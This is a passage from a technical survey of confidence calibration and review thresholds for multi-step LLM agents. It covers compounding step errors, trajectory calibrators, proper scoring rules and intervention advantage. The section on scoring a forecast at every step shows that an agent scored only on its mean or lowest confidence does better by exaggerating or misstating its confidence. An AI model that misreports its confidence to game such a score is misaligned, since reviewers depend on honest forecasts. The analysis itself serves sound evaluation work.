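Dependence between steps matters little when there are only two and both are reliable. If each is right 90% of the time, the chance that both are right is 0.81 under independence and between 0.80 and 0.90 under any kind of dependence. Dependence matters much more over long runs. With 20 steps that are each right 95% of the time, independence gives 0.36, but the true value could be anywhere from 0 (if every run contains exactly one error) to 0.95 (if errors always occur together).

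With more than two steps, the step confidences and the correlation between every pair of steps still don't determine the probability that all the steps are right. Suppose you toss two fair coins, and step 1 is right if the first shows heads, step 2 if the second shows heads, and step 3 if the coins match. Each step is right half the time and every pair is uncorrelated, but all three are right whenever both coins show heads, which happens 1/4 of the time. If the three steps were independent, they would all be right only 1/8 of the time.

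There is a product that is always exact. Let q_t be the probability that step t is right given that all earlier steps were right. By the chain rule of probability,

P(all T steps right) = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T

In the example with one coin, q₁ is 1/2, and q₂ is 1 if the steps always succeed together and 0 if they never do. A calibrated step confidence can differ from q_t because calibration averages over all steps with the same confidence, including those that follow a mistake the agent hasn't noticed.

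Estimating q_t requires runs without any mistake so far, and these become rare. If every q_t is 0.9, only about 120 of 1,000 runs are still free of errors after 20 steps. Lin and colleagues also derive how far q_k lies from the ordinary accuracy p_k of step k:

q_k − p_k = ρ_k × √(p_k(1 − p_k)) × √((1 − R) / R)

Here R is the probability that all steps before k are right, and ρ_k is the correlation between step k being right and all earlier steps being right. With p_k = 0.9 and ρ_k = 0.1, the gap is 0.03 when half of the runs are still free of errors and 0.09 when only a tenth are. Weak dependence can therefore have a large effect late in a run. If the correlations are positive, multiplying ordinary accuracies underestimates the chance of success.

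### When one wrong step is not fatal

The chain rule gives the probability that a run contains no wrong step. This equals the probability of success only if every wrong step causes the task to fail and every run without a wrong step succeeds.

Lin and colleagues' runs on ALFWorld, the household simulation, show how far agents depart from this. ALFWorld's planner works out the actions still needed from any state, and a step counts as wrong if it makes this plan longer. The last row of the table is calculated from the published counts and success rates.

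| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one wrong step | 201 of 512 | 258 of 416 |
| Of these, plan later back to its length before the error | 60% | 63% |
| Of these, run succeeded | 10% | 8% |
| Runs without a wrong step that succeeded | 78% | 71% |

Agents usually undid their first error but still failed. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps spent on repairs, since each run was limited to 50 steps. Hard tasks could also cause both more errors and more failures, and these figures don't separate the two explanations. Some runs failed without a wrong step, which is possible because the label accepts steps that make no progress, and an agent can keep taking them until it reaches the limit.

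Average confidence in the first wrong step was high, at 0.86 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.84 for Llama. Judging from Qwen's accuracy and the signed gaps, its average confidence over its first ten steps was only about 0.74, so a reviewer who checked its least confident steps might well have missed the error.

### A label that makes the product exact

Changing the label can restore the link between steps and success. Lin and colleagues consider counting a step as right exactly when the run can still succeed after it. A run then succeeds if and only if all its steps are right, whether or not the agent can recover from mistakes. This label also explains the coin example in which the task never succeeds. Step 1 is now always wrong because the task fails however the coin lands, so a confidence of 0.5 in it is too high.

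But nobody can observe this label while the agent is working. Even after a failed run, it may be unclear when success became impossible. One could continue the run many times from each step and see whether any attempt succeeds, but this takes a lot of compute, and it isn't possible if an action such as a payment can't be undone. Estimating the label is essentially the same problem as estimating whether the run will succeed.

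The label also changes what a reviewer would look for. In the failed hotel booking, opening the wrong package at step 4 would count as right, because the agent could still go back. If the booking can't be cancelled, the only wrong step is the checkout at step 6, because it is the last chance to save the booking, even though the mistake happened at step 4.

### How strongly are step errors coupled?

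Lin and colleagues first measured dependence in chains of four unrelated questions from GSM8K (school mathematics) or TriviaQA (trivia). Qwen2.5-32B answered the questions either in one shared conversation or in separate ones, with 150 chains in each condition. A chain succeeded if the model answered all four questions correctly.

| Condition | Step accuracy | Step ECE | Chain success | ECE of the product | Correlation of step errors (95% interval) |
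|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, shared | 0.782 | 0.175 | 0.420 | 0.420 | 0.089 (0.023 to 0.159) |
| GSM8K, separate | 0.792 | 0.184 | 0.380 | 0.528 | 0.000 (−0.072 to 0.086) |
| TriviaQA, shared | 0.740 | 0.159 | 0.293 | 0.361 | 0.001 (−0.069 to 0.086) |
| TriviaQA, separate | 0.730 | 0.203 | 0.287 | 0.466 | 0.019 (−0.056 to 0.095) |

The errors were nearly independent, but the product of stated confidences was still badly wrong in all four conditions. The model stated an average confidence of 0.90 to 0.98 per question, and multiplying these values compounds the overconfidence. In the shared GSM8K condition, the stated confidences multiply to 0.840 on average and the actual accuracies to 0.372, while the chains' actual success rate was 0.420. Overconfidence therefore raised the estimate by 0.468, and ignoring dependence lowered it by only 0.048.

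A logistic regression on five summary statistics of each chain's step confidences, including their mean and product, reduced the ECE to between 0.039 and 0.175. The regression does not model dependence between steps, so it mostly corrected overconfidence.

Near-zero correlations are unsurprising for unrelated questions. Lin and colleagues found stronger correlations on ALFWorld, where each step builds on earlier ones. They compared repeated attempts at the same game, so differences in difficulty between games couldn't produce the correlation. The table shows the correlation between a step being right and all earlier steps being right, under three labels.

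| A step is right if | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| It does not lengthen the remaining plan | 0.035 (0.002 to 0.067) | 0.021 (−0.006 to 0.047) |
| The simulation allows the action | 0.178 (0.123 to 0.236) | 0.267 (0.202 to 0.329) |
| It shortens the remaining plan | 0.395 (0.304 to 0.478) | 0.265 (0.119 to 0.404) |

For Qwen3.5-9B, the choice of label changes the correlation by a factor of eleven. About 96% of steps count as correct under the most lenient label, which leaves few errors to correlate.

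Even under that label, dependence between steps adds up over a long run. Multiplying Qwen's step accuracies gives a 49% chance of no wrong step in the first 20, but the actual share was 62%. Over the first 50 steps, the figures are 14% and 27%. The correlation between steps falls from 0.079 when all games are pooled to 0.035 within games, so part of this gap comes from some games being harder than others.

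The product of stated step confidences, used as a running forecast of success, can still rank runs fairly well. On ALFWorld its AUC was 0.732 for Qwen and 0.662 for Llama, far above the agents' own forecasts of success. But the product never rises during a run, so it partly reflects how many steps have been taken, and the step number alone ranked runs better for both models. On Qwen2.5-32B's short HotpotQA runs, the product had an AUC of 0.630, higher than both the agent's own forecast and the step number.

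### One number for the whole run

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) summarised each run by its last, mean or lowest stated confidence. Using the lowest assumes that a run is only as reliable as its weakest step, as Mavi and colleagues did for multi-step answers. The table covers a plain agent and a modified one that keeps its earlier statements of doubt in memory and reconsiders actions when its confidence is low. Each cell gives the values for the last, mean and lowest confidence, in that order. The constant's Brier score is calculated from the success rate.

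| Agent and benchmark | ECE | Brier | Constant's Brier | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, ALFWorld | 0.306 / 0.286 / 0.255 | 0.258 / 0.272 / 0.236 | 0.232 | 0.913 / 0.783 / 0.667 |
| Modified, ALFWorld | 0.174 / 0.162 / 0.093 | 0.218 / 0.198 / 0.176 | 0.191 | 0.968 / 0.905 / 0.791 |
| Plain, WebShop | 0.335 / 0.342 / 0.329 | 0.288 / 0.305 / 0.298 | 0.207 | 0.863 / 0.758 / 0.608 |
| Modified, WebShop | 0.188 / 0.215 / 0.210 | 0.242 / 0.236 / 0.235 | 0.245 | 0.888 / 0.782 / 0.755 |

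Which summary is best depends on the metric. In all 14 combinations of agent and benchmark in the paper, which include five other agents, the last confidence has the highest AUC and the lowest confidence has the lowest AUC. But the lowest confidence has the best Brier score for every agent on ALFWorld and for three of the seven on WebShop.

A likely reason is that the agents are overconfident. The lowest number in a run is closer to the true success rate even if the step that produced it was harmless, so using it is a crude recalibration. The lowest number also tends to fall in longer runs because each step is another chance for a low one. The last confidence is based on everything the agent has seen. An agent still searching for an object at step 50 has good reason to expect failure, but a warning that late is of little use.

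None of the plain agent's six Brier scores is better than that of a constant forecast equal to its success rate, even though its AUC reaches 0.913. The modified agent clearly improves on the equivalent constant forecast only on ALFWorld, when the lowest step confidence is used as the forecast, with a Brier skill score of 0.08.

### Learning a calibrator from whole runs

Instead of choosing one summary by hand, a developer can let labelled runs decide how to combine many. Zhang and colleagues do this with Holistic Trajectory Calibration, the method proposed in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*. It takes the token probabilities of a finished run and computes 48 features in four groups:

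- 19 describe how confidence changes during the run, such as the largest drop between two steps.
- 14 describe the first and last steps.
- 10 describe how much confidence fluctuates within steps.
- 5 describe the run's size, such as the number of steps and of tokens per step.

A logistic regression then turns the features into a probability of success. One version keeps all 48 features. Another uses a penalty that sets many weights to zero, leaving an average of 5 to 23 features, depending on the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues chose a simple model because they had at most 500 labelled runs per benchmark. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, the logistic regression was more accurate and more stable than neural networks trained on 100 to 400 runs.

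The table compares the smaller version with two simpler methods on SimpleQA, GPQA and the very difficult questions of HLE. Each cell gives ECE, Brier score and AUC, in that order.

| Benchmark | Stated confidence | Token probability of the last step, after temperature scaling | Trained calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 / 0.196 / 0.655 | 0.071 / 0.178 / 0.698 | 0.068 / 0.140 / 0.752 |
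| GPQA | 0.454 / 0.523 / 0.593 | 0.139 / 0.258 / 0.610 | 0.102 / 0.213 / 0.706 |
| HLE | 0.656 / 0.531 / 0.614 | 0.436 / 0.278 / 0.628 | 0.031 / 0.090 / 0.644 |

The largest improvement, on HLE, is due in large part to the choice of baseline. Temperature scaling in its usual form can pull a confidence of 0.9 towards 0.5 but never below it. If an agent nearly always fails, the scaled confidence stays far too high, whereas a logistic regression has an intercept that can lower every forecast. A fairer baseline would have fitted an intercept and a slope to the last step's confidence. At a success rate of 10%, a constant forecast of 10% would also get a Brier score of 0.090. Ranking improves more modestly, with AUC rising by 0.053 on SimpleQA, 0.057 on GPQA and 0.016 on HLE over the best untrained method on each benchmark.

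A calibrator trained on one benchmark may rank runs on another as well as a calibrator trained there, but give the wrong probabilities. When Zhang and colleagues trained on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, and tested on HLE, the AUC was 0.645, about the same as after training on HLE itself, but the ECE rose from 0.031 to 0.504. Transfer between similar tasks went better. On HotpotQA, a calibrator trained on SimpleQA had an ECE of 0.070, compared with 0.082 for one trained on HotpotQA.

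Zhang and colleagues also trained a general calibrator on seven benchmarks and tested it on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for general assistants. It had a lower ECE than a calibrator trained on GAIA (0.118 against 0.142), but a worse Brier score (0.245 against 0.233) and AUC (0.647 against 0.686). Always predicting the overall success rate gives a Brier score of 0.25 or lower, so the general calibrator's score was at most 2% better than that. Despite its lower ECE, its predictions gave little information about which runs would succeed.

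Pooling the seven benchmarks makes the method look better at ranking runs than it is on any one of them. Its AUC is 0.843 on all 3,446 runs, while its best result on a single benchmark is 0.816 and most are below 0.76. The larger training set may have helped, but the calibrator can also raise its AUC by separating easy benchmarks from hard ones. The five features about the run's size alone give an AUC of 0.783.

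The calibrator needs the last step and the total length, so it can help someone decide whether to accept a finished run, but not whether to stop a run in progress. Its most informative features usually come from the first or last step. They indicate whether the run is likely to have failed, not which step caused the failure.

### Scoring a forecast at every step

For decisions during a run, the agent has to forecast success as it goes. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, propose a way to score all these forecasts together. If F_t is the eventual-success confidence at step t and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, their Trajectory Proper Score is

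TPS = Σ_t w_t × S(F_t, Y)

S can be any strictly proper score, written so that higher is better. One option is the negative squared error, −(F_t − Y)². Raghu and colleagues mainly use the log score, which is ln F_t after a success and ln(1 − F_t) after a failure. The weights w_t are positive and add up to 1. By default, earlier steps count more, with weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 in a run of three steps.

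Truthful reporting is optimal for the same reason as with a single Brier score. Let p_t be the true chance of success given everything that has happened up to step t. The agent's expected score at step t is highest if F_t = p_t, whatever it reports at other steps. Every weight is positive, so any other forecast lowers the expected total, and forecasts at other steps can't offset the loss. Unlike multiplying step confidences, this argument doesn't require the steps to be independent.

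Scoring only a summary of the run breaks this property. In a two-step example from Raghu and colleagues, the chance of success is 0.5 at step 1 and is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.3 at step 2. The table gives the expected Brier score (lower is better) for three ways of reporting confidence, depending on what the evaluator scores. Some of the values were calculated for this report from their example.

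| Stated confidence | Last | Mean | Lowest | Every step, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, then 0.7 or 0.3 (truthful) | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 0.5, then 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1, then 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.355 |

If the evaluator scores the mean, an agent does better by exaggerating at step 2, because that moves the mean to the correct final probability. If the evaluator scores the lowest confidence, the agent does better by claiming certainty at step 1. Scoring only the last confidence doesn't lower an honest agent's score, but the agent could then report any number at step 1 without affecting the result. Only the score over every step is better for an agent that reports truthfully throughout.

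When runs differ in length, the default weights can give the best score to a wrong forecast. The proof covers runs of a fixed length, but Raghu and colleagues' experiments set the weights from each run's actual length, which the agent doesn't know in advance. For example, if half of all runs succeed after three steps and half fail after nine, the first step has a weight of 0.5 in successful runs and 0.2 in failed ones. The forecast that scores best on average at that step is then 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.10) = 0.71, although the true probability of success is 0.5. Weights that depend only on the step number avoid this problem.

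Raghu and colleagues compared how AUC and their score respond to recalibration. They had the model Gemma 4 31B state its confidence on 201 runs of Tau2-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations with tools. Most confidences were close to 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00. Recalibration with a fitted slope and intercept lowered the AUC by only 0.010 but raised the log score by 5.67 nats (units of the natural logarithm).

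The recalibrated forecasts were still only 0.008 nats better than a constant forecast of the success rate, so most of the 5.67-nat improvement came from removing extreme errors. The size of that improvement also depends on how the software caps confidences. If a run fails, a confidence of 0.95 gives a loss of 3.0 nats, so an average loss this large can only come from confidences much closer to 1. A confidence of exactly 1 would give an infinite loss, so the software has to cap it. With a cap of 0.999, each such failure adds 6.9 nats, and with a cap of 0.999999 it adds 13.8. The test shows convincingly that AUC can miss terrible calibration, but the 5.67 figure has little meaning outside this set-up.

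### Runs that never finish

A run that reaches its step limit may have no observed outcome, and dropping such runs can remove the hardest tasks. Raghu and colleagues extend their score to include unfinished runs. If the chance that the run would have succeeded with more steps is known, they average the scores for success and failure, weighted by that chance. This requires the stopping rule to be unrelated to how the run was going. A fixed step limit meets this condition, but a monitor that stops runs when they look hopeless does not. If the chance is unknown, a simpler version counts every unfinished run as a failure.

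They tried the simpler version on 500 runs of WebShop, the simulated shop. They excluded 192 runs that stopped because the agent's output was malformed, since such errors are probably related to success. Of the other 308 runs, 163 finished, after 9.9 steps on average, and 145 reached the 30-step limit. Average stated confidence differed by only 0.007 between the two groups, so it barely reflected that the agent was struggling.

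Including the unfinished runs raised the log score of the recalibrated confidence from −0.816 to −0.657 nats (interval for the change 0.133 to 0.188). The method assumed that all of these runs had failed, which favored the recalibrated confidence because it was fairly low, so the gain doesn't mean that the agent forecast them better. A score based on token probabilities, which averaged above 0.5, lost 2.07 nats under the same assumption.

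Whether the assumption distorts the result depends on the question being asked. Raghu and colleagues show that the simpler version rewards an agent for stating the probability that it will finish within the limit and succeed. That is the relevant probability for someone who won't allow more steps, since for them a run that hits the limit has failed.

The score doesn't measure how well the forecasts identify the step that needs review, however the unfinished runs are handled. In the failed hotel booking, truthful forecasts might be 0.7 for the first three steps, 0.2 for steps 4 and 5, after the wrong package opens, and 0.05 for step 6, after the checkout. The wrong click causes the drop at step 4, but the lowest forecast is at step 6. A reviewer could look for the largest drop, but the score doesn't measure whether that drop is at the right step. With equal weights, these six forecasts would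 get the same score for this run in any order, because all six steps share its outcome.

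## Which metric fits which review decision?

When reviewers can check a fixed number of steps per task, the metric should measure how well confidence ranks steps within each task. If all tasks share one review budget, it should also measure ranking across tasks. A rule that weighs expected damage against the cost of a review needs calibrated probabilities. ECE, the Brier score and AUC each suit some of these decisions, but none of them measures how much harm an error does or whether intervening would prevent that harm.

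### One budget per task, or one for all tasks

Suppose an easy task has two right steps at 0.95 and 0.90 confidence and a wrong one at 0.80, while a hard task has two right steps at 0.40 and 0.30 and a wrong one at 0.20. Within-task AUC is 1 for both tasks, so a reviewer who checks the least confident step in each finds both mistakes. If the reviewer instead checks the two least confident steps overall, both come from the hard task, and the easy task fails because its mistake is missed. In this example, the problem shows up in pooled AUC but not in within-task AUC, because pooled AUC falls to 0.75 when the hard task's right steps rank below the easy task's wrong step.

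A shared review budget can rescue different numbers of tasks even when pooled AUC is perfect. Suppose one task has three wrong steps, two other tasks have one each, and all five wrong steps have lower confidence than every right step. Reviewing the three lowest-confidence steps catches three wrong steps. This rescues two tasks if the two single mistakes rank lowest, but only one if the first task's three mistakes do.

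Pooled ranking is what matters when each wrong step does its own damage, for example when one reviewer screens the outgoing emails of many agents. The pooled metrics also use every labelled step, whereas within-task AUC drops tasks whose steps are all right or all wrong. They are also easy to compute. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that calibration metrics need only a confidence and a correctness judgment per example, and that most benchmarks already supply both. They checked the public reports for recent releases from nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them, so reporting even a pooled ECE would be an improvement.

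A developer who can run each task twice may prefer to choose between the finished attempts, which requires ranking attempts at the same task. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that always choosing the better of two attempts would raise success on the HotpotQA questions by 7 to 11 points, more than they gained by intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail.

### When is a step worth reviewing?

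Chow's rule, published in 1970 for classifiers that may decline to answer, compares the expected loss from acting with the cost of not acting. Let L be the damage from executing a wrong step and r the cost of a review, and assume for now that the reviewer always repairs a wrong step. A step with confidence c is wrong with probability 1 − c if the confidence is calibrated, so a review pays off when

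(1 − c) × L > r, or equivalently c < 1 − r/L

If a review costs $2 and a wrong step costs $20, the agent should ask for a review when its confidence in the step is below 0.90. If a wrong step costs only $2.50, the threshold drops to 0.20.

The rule uses the confidence as a probability, so good ranking can't make up for poor calibration. For example, an agent might state 0.95 on steps that are right 70% of the time. If each wrong step does $20 of damage and a review costs $2, the agent executes all these steps without review and loses an average of $6 per step. AUC can't detect this problem because it depends only on the order of the confidence values, not their size.

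Calibration alone isn't enough either. If 80% of steps are right and the agent always states 0.80, every step goes to review, at $2 each. A second agent states 0.95 on two thirds of its steps and 0.50 on the rest, and both numbers are accurate. It executes the confident steps at an expected loss of $1 each and sends the others to review, so its average cost is $1.33 per step. Both agents have an ECE of 0, but the second has a lower (better) Brier score, 0.115 against 0.160.

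The Brier score has a direct interpretation in terms of costs. Set L to 1 and suppose that r could be anything between 0 and 1 with equal probability. For a step with confidence c and label y, the average cost of following Chow's rule is

½ × (c − y)² + ½ × (1 − y)

Averaged over all steps, this cost is half the Brier score plus half the error rate. For the same set of steps, a lower Brier score therefore means a lower average cost. This is a good argument for using the Brier score when the costs are unknown. The argument is weaker when a review costs much less than the damage, because the average counts a review that costs 90% of the damage as heavily as one that costs 5%.

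Real reviewers miss errors and sometimes spoil steps that were right. If a reviewer repairs a wrong step with probability s and ruins a right one with probability d, a review pays off when

c < (s − r/L) / (s + d)

With s = 0.8, d = 0.05 and the costs above, the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.82. If reviews are free, the condition becomes 1 − c > d / (s + d). Vasudev and colleagues use the same condition for whole tasks, with the agent's failure rate in place of 1 − c. They recommend estimating s and d in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before turning on any intervention.

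### Thresholds in a live run

Zeng and colleagues simulate reviews by choosing steps in hindsight, whereas a live system needs a threshold set in advance. In the fictional runs below, the reviewer may check one step per run.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy website | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.75 (wrong) | 0.90 |
| Hard website | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 (wrong) |

After the runs finish, the reviewer can find both mistakes by checking the step with the lowest confidence in each run. During a live run, a threshold of 0.80 catches the mistake on the easy website but uses the other review on step 1 of the hard one. A threshold of 0.40 catches the mistake on the hard website but flags nothing on the easy one. No single threshold catches both mistakes, even though within-task AUC is 1.

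A threshold applied during a run needs scores that mean the same thing on every task, which pooled metrics partly check. If confidence drifts with the step number, as in the experiments of Lin and colleagues, the same score can also mean different things within one run. A threshold suits a shared review budget better than a fixed number of reviews per task because it allows more reviews for hard tasks than for easy ones.

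ECE averages over the whole range of confidence, but a live system depends on what happens near its confidence threshold. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) uses target calibration error instead. The evaluator chooses a target, such as a 5% error rate among the answers the model gives, tunes the threshold to meet it, and measures the gap between the target and the error rate on test data. The metric averages this gap over a range of targets. For agents, the tuning and test data should come from different tasks.

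A very high threshold isn't always safer. Among the 10% of steps where Hathidara's agents were most confident, those with higher confidence didn't reliably succeed more often. Hathidara advises trusting a broad band of high confidence instead of only the highest values.

### Risk-coverage curves

A risk-coverage curve shows the effect of every threshold. Coverage is the share of steps that the agent executes without review, and selective risk is the error rate among those steps. In the earlier ten-step example, the five steps at 0.9 confidence included one error and the five at 0.5 included four. Selective risk is therefore 20% at 50% coverage and 50% at full coverage. A reviewer who can check a tenth of the steps can read off the risk at 90% coverage.

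Many studies reduce the risk-coverage curve to the area under it (AURC), where lower is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets this area as the expected risk when someone picks the coverage uniformly at random. Reviewers don't pick coverage this way. A team that can check 10% of steps accepts the other 90% unchecked, so it has little use for the risk at 20% coverage.

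The area also depends on the base rate, because ordering cases at random gives an area equal to the overall error rate. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) therefore rescales it so that a perfect order scores 0 and a random one scores 1. The paper also reports a second measure, closer to a review budget, which is the share of the achievable error reduction that a score delivers when the system may reject up to a given percentage of cases.

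In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) trace another flaw, which rescaling doesn't fix, to the averaging. An error near the top of the confidence ranking counts at almost every coverage level, and at low coverage it is divided by only a few accepted cases. With ten steps, an error on the most confident step adds 0.293 to the area, and one on the least confident step adds 0.010.

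The area under the risk-coverage curve can rank the worse system first. Suppose agent S makes one error in ten steps, on its most confident step, and agent T makes two, on its third and fourth most confident steps. T has the lower, and therefore better, area (0.252 against 0.293), even though it makes twice as many errors and has a higher risk at every coverage from 40% up. Traub and colleagues propose dividing the accepted errors by all cases instead of only the accepted ones, which gives the average risk of an undetected error. On this measure S scores 0.10 and T scores 0.15, which ranks S first. In their comparison of 13 confidence scores on six datasets, changing the metric substantially altered the ranking of the scores on five.

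Neither area distinguishes a harmless error from a costly one if both count simply as wrong. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same risk at every coverage and still differ in cost. For example, suppose an agent makes two errors in ten steps, a useless search and a payment to the wrong person, and they rank third and eighth from most to least confident. A reviewer who checks the less confident half catches only the error in eighth place, but the curve is the same whichever error that is. Lin and colleagues add that the curve leaves out the cost of stopping an agent in the middle of a task, when work is half finished or can't be undone.

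### A metric with costs in it

Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *MICE for CATs*, grade confidence by the value of the decisions it leads to. Their setting is a language model that proposes a tool call, such as a web search or a command that deletes a file. The agent makes the call if the confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise does nothing. A correct call earns 1, doing nothing earns 0, and an incorrect call costs f. The same reasoning as in Chow's rule gives a threshold of

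f / (1 + f)

Expected tool-calling utility is the average amount earned per proposed call under this rule. Subramani and colleagues set f to 1/9, 1 and 9 for three levels of risk, which gives thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

MICE is a confidence score based on the model's internal states. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the state of each layer can be translated into a preliminary output. MICE measures how similar each preliminary output is to the final tool call. A small classifier combines these similarities with the token probabilities to estimate whether the call is correct. The idea is that a call that emerged gradually over the later layers may be more reliable than one that changed drastically at the end.

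Subramani and colleagues tested MICE on 750 requests involving 50 tools. Each table cell lists results for Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, in that order. Calibration error is a smoothed version of ECE. The MICE row uses a random forest, the better of two classifiers.

| Confidence score | Calibration error | Utility, low risk | Utility, high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.184 / 0.229 / 0.312 | 0.351 / 0.240 / 0.231 | −0.323 / −0.579 / −1.528 |
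| Token probability, recalibrated | 0.041 / 0.050 / 0.036 | 0.356 / 0.229 / 0.229 | 0.000 / 0.000 / 0.000 |
| MICE | 0.040 / 0.032 / 0.041 | 0.356 / 0.248 / 0.237 | 0.024 / 0.023 / 0.013 |

At low risk, the choice of score hardly matters because making almost every call is close to the best policy. At high risk, relying on raw token probabilities is worse than never calling a tool. Recalibration prevents these losses but does no better than never calling a tool, probably because the recalibrated score almost never exceeds 0.9. MICE has about the same calibration error as the recalibrated score, but it identifies some calls that are safe to make. Its advantage at high risk is statistically significant for the two larger models.

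The gain is small in absolute terms. MICE scores 0.024 at high risk. If the low-risk result for Llama 3 comes from making nearly every call, about 42% of its calls are correct, and a rule that made only the correct calls would score 0.42 at any level of risk. On tools missing from its training data, MICE did no better than the recalibrated token probabilities.

Expected tool-calling utility requires a numerical penalty for the harm a wrong call does, and using the same penalty for every call is crude. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty should ideally depend on the tool and its arguments, because a wrong search wastes a little time while a wrong deletion may destroy a user's files. Their metric also treats each call separately, so it leaves out what happens later in the run.

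### Would stepping in change the outcome?

Lin and colleagues contrast an agent that opens the wrong file with one that sends an email to the wrong person. Both runs may be equally likely to fail, but only the wrong file is easy to put right. The agent also can't tell from a single confidence score what kind of help it needs. It should ask the user if the request was ambiguous, and look the fact up if it lacks one.

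Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, define the quantity that the decision depends on. If h is the history of the run so far, U is the final utility including all costs, and i is an available intervention, the intervention advantage is

A_i(h) = E[U | intervene with i at h] − E[U | continue at h]

If the only options are to continue or intervene, the system should intervene whenever the advantage of intervening is positive. Suppose success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and handing over to an expert subtracts 0.1. Two runs each have a 20% chance of success if the agent continues. In one, the expert would succeed 90% of the time, so the advantage is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.6. In the other, the agent has already made a payment that can't be refunded, and the expert would also succeed only 20% of the time, so the advantage is −0.1. Chow's rule covers the special case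 in which the benefit of a review depends only on the confidence.

Ordinary logs record only what happened after the action the agent took. Zhang and colleagues therefore replayed runs on ALFWorld, the household simulation, up to a chosen point and tried each option from there: letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert, or quitting. They trained predictors on these outcomes and measured regret, the utility lost compared with the best option. The predictors in the table used the same inputs and type of model and differed only in the quantity they learned to predict.

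| What the predictor learned | Regret |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent fails if it continues | 0.513 |
| Utility of continuing | 0.451 |
| Intervention advantage | 0.152 |
| Whether the expert succeeds | 0.124 |
| Utility of handing over | 0.094 |
| Utility of handing over and of continuing | 0.069 |

Predicting the advantage isn't the best choice here because quitting is a third option. The advantage is only the difference between handing over and continuing, so it doesn't show whether quitting is better than both.

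Recalibrating the failure forecast can't close this gap, because runs that had the same score before recalibration still share a score afterwards. Among states with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was the best option in 46% of cases and quitting was best in 48%. In a related test, recalibration cut the ECE of a confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006, but its regret stayed at 0.318.

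Zhang and colleagues then ran 300 new tasks live, with GPT-5.4 as the expert. A controller that handed over to the expert when failure looked likely did so in 48% of tasks, and 37% succeeded. A controller trained on the outcomes of interventions handed over in 35% of tasks, and 45% succeeded. This is good evidence that the training target matters, though the second controller also used more information about the run than a single risk score. On two reasoning benchmarks, where the only intervention was having the same model check its answer, regret fell by at most 0.03.

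Intervention advantage is also hard to measure. The method requires a replayable environment, and collecting the extra outcomes roughly doubled the cost of running the agent from each chosen point. The labels may be unstable too. When Zhang and colleagues repeated 72 ALFWorld cases five times, the best option changed in 4.2% of them. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) used a similar method for agents with tools, and the best action changed at 345 of 725 points across three rounds of labelling. In that study, continuous intervention lowered the benchmark score, while a rule that returned control to the agent after three repeated choices raised it.

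Changing the threshold cannot fix an intervention that does more harm than good. Vasudev and colleagues tested one agent on HotpotQA with six thresholds between 0.4 and 0.9 for intervention by a critic. The agent's success rate ranged from 43% to 54%, compared with 57% when the critic never intervened.

### What a study should report

A study that records the task, step number, confidence and label of every step can compute all of the following without running the agent again:

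- **Base rate and Brier skill**, because the same Brier score can be good on one benchmark and worse than a constant forecast on another.
- **Within-task step AUC**, with the number of tasks behind it, because nearly all the pairs in pooled AUC come from different tasks.
- **Recall of wrong steps at m reviews**, meaning the share of all wrong steps among the m least confident of each task, because AUC averages over the whole ranking and a reviewer sees only the bottom of it.
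- **Success under review, with random and oracle selection alongside**, because almost any order looks good on short runs, and no order can rescue a task with more than m wrong steps.
- **A step-number baseline**, because position alone can predict the label, and a live system can count steps for free.
- **Intervals from resampling whole tasks**, because errors within a task are related, and intervals that treat steps as independent come out too narrow.
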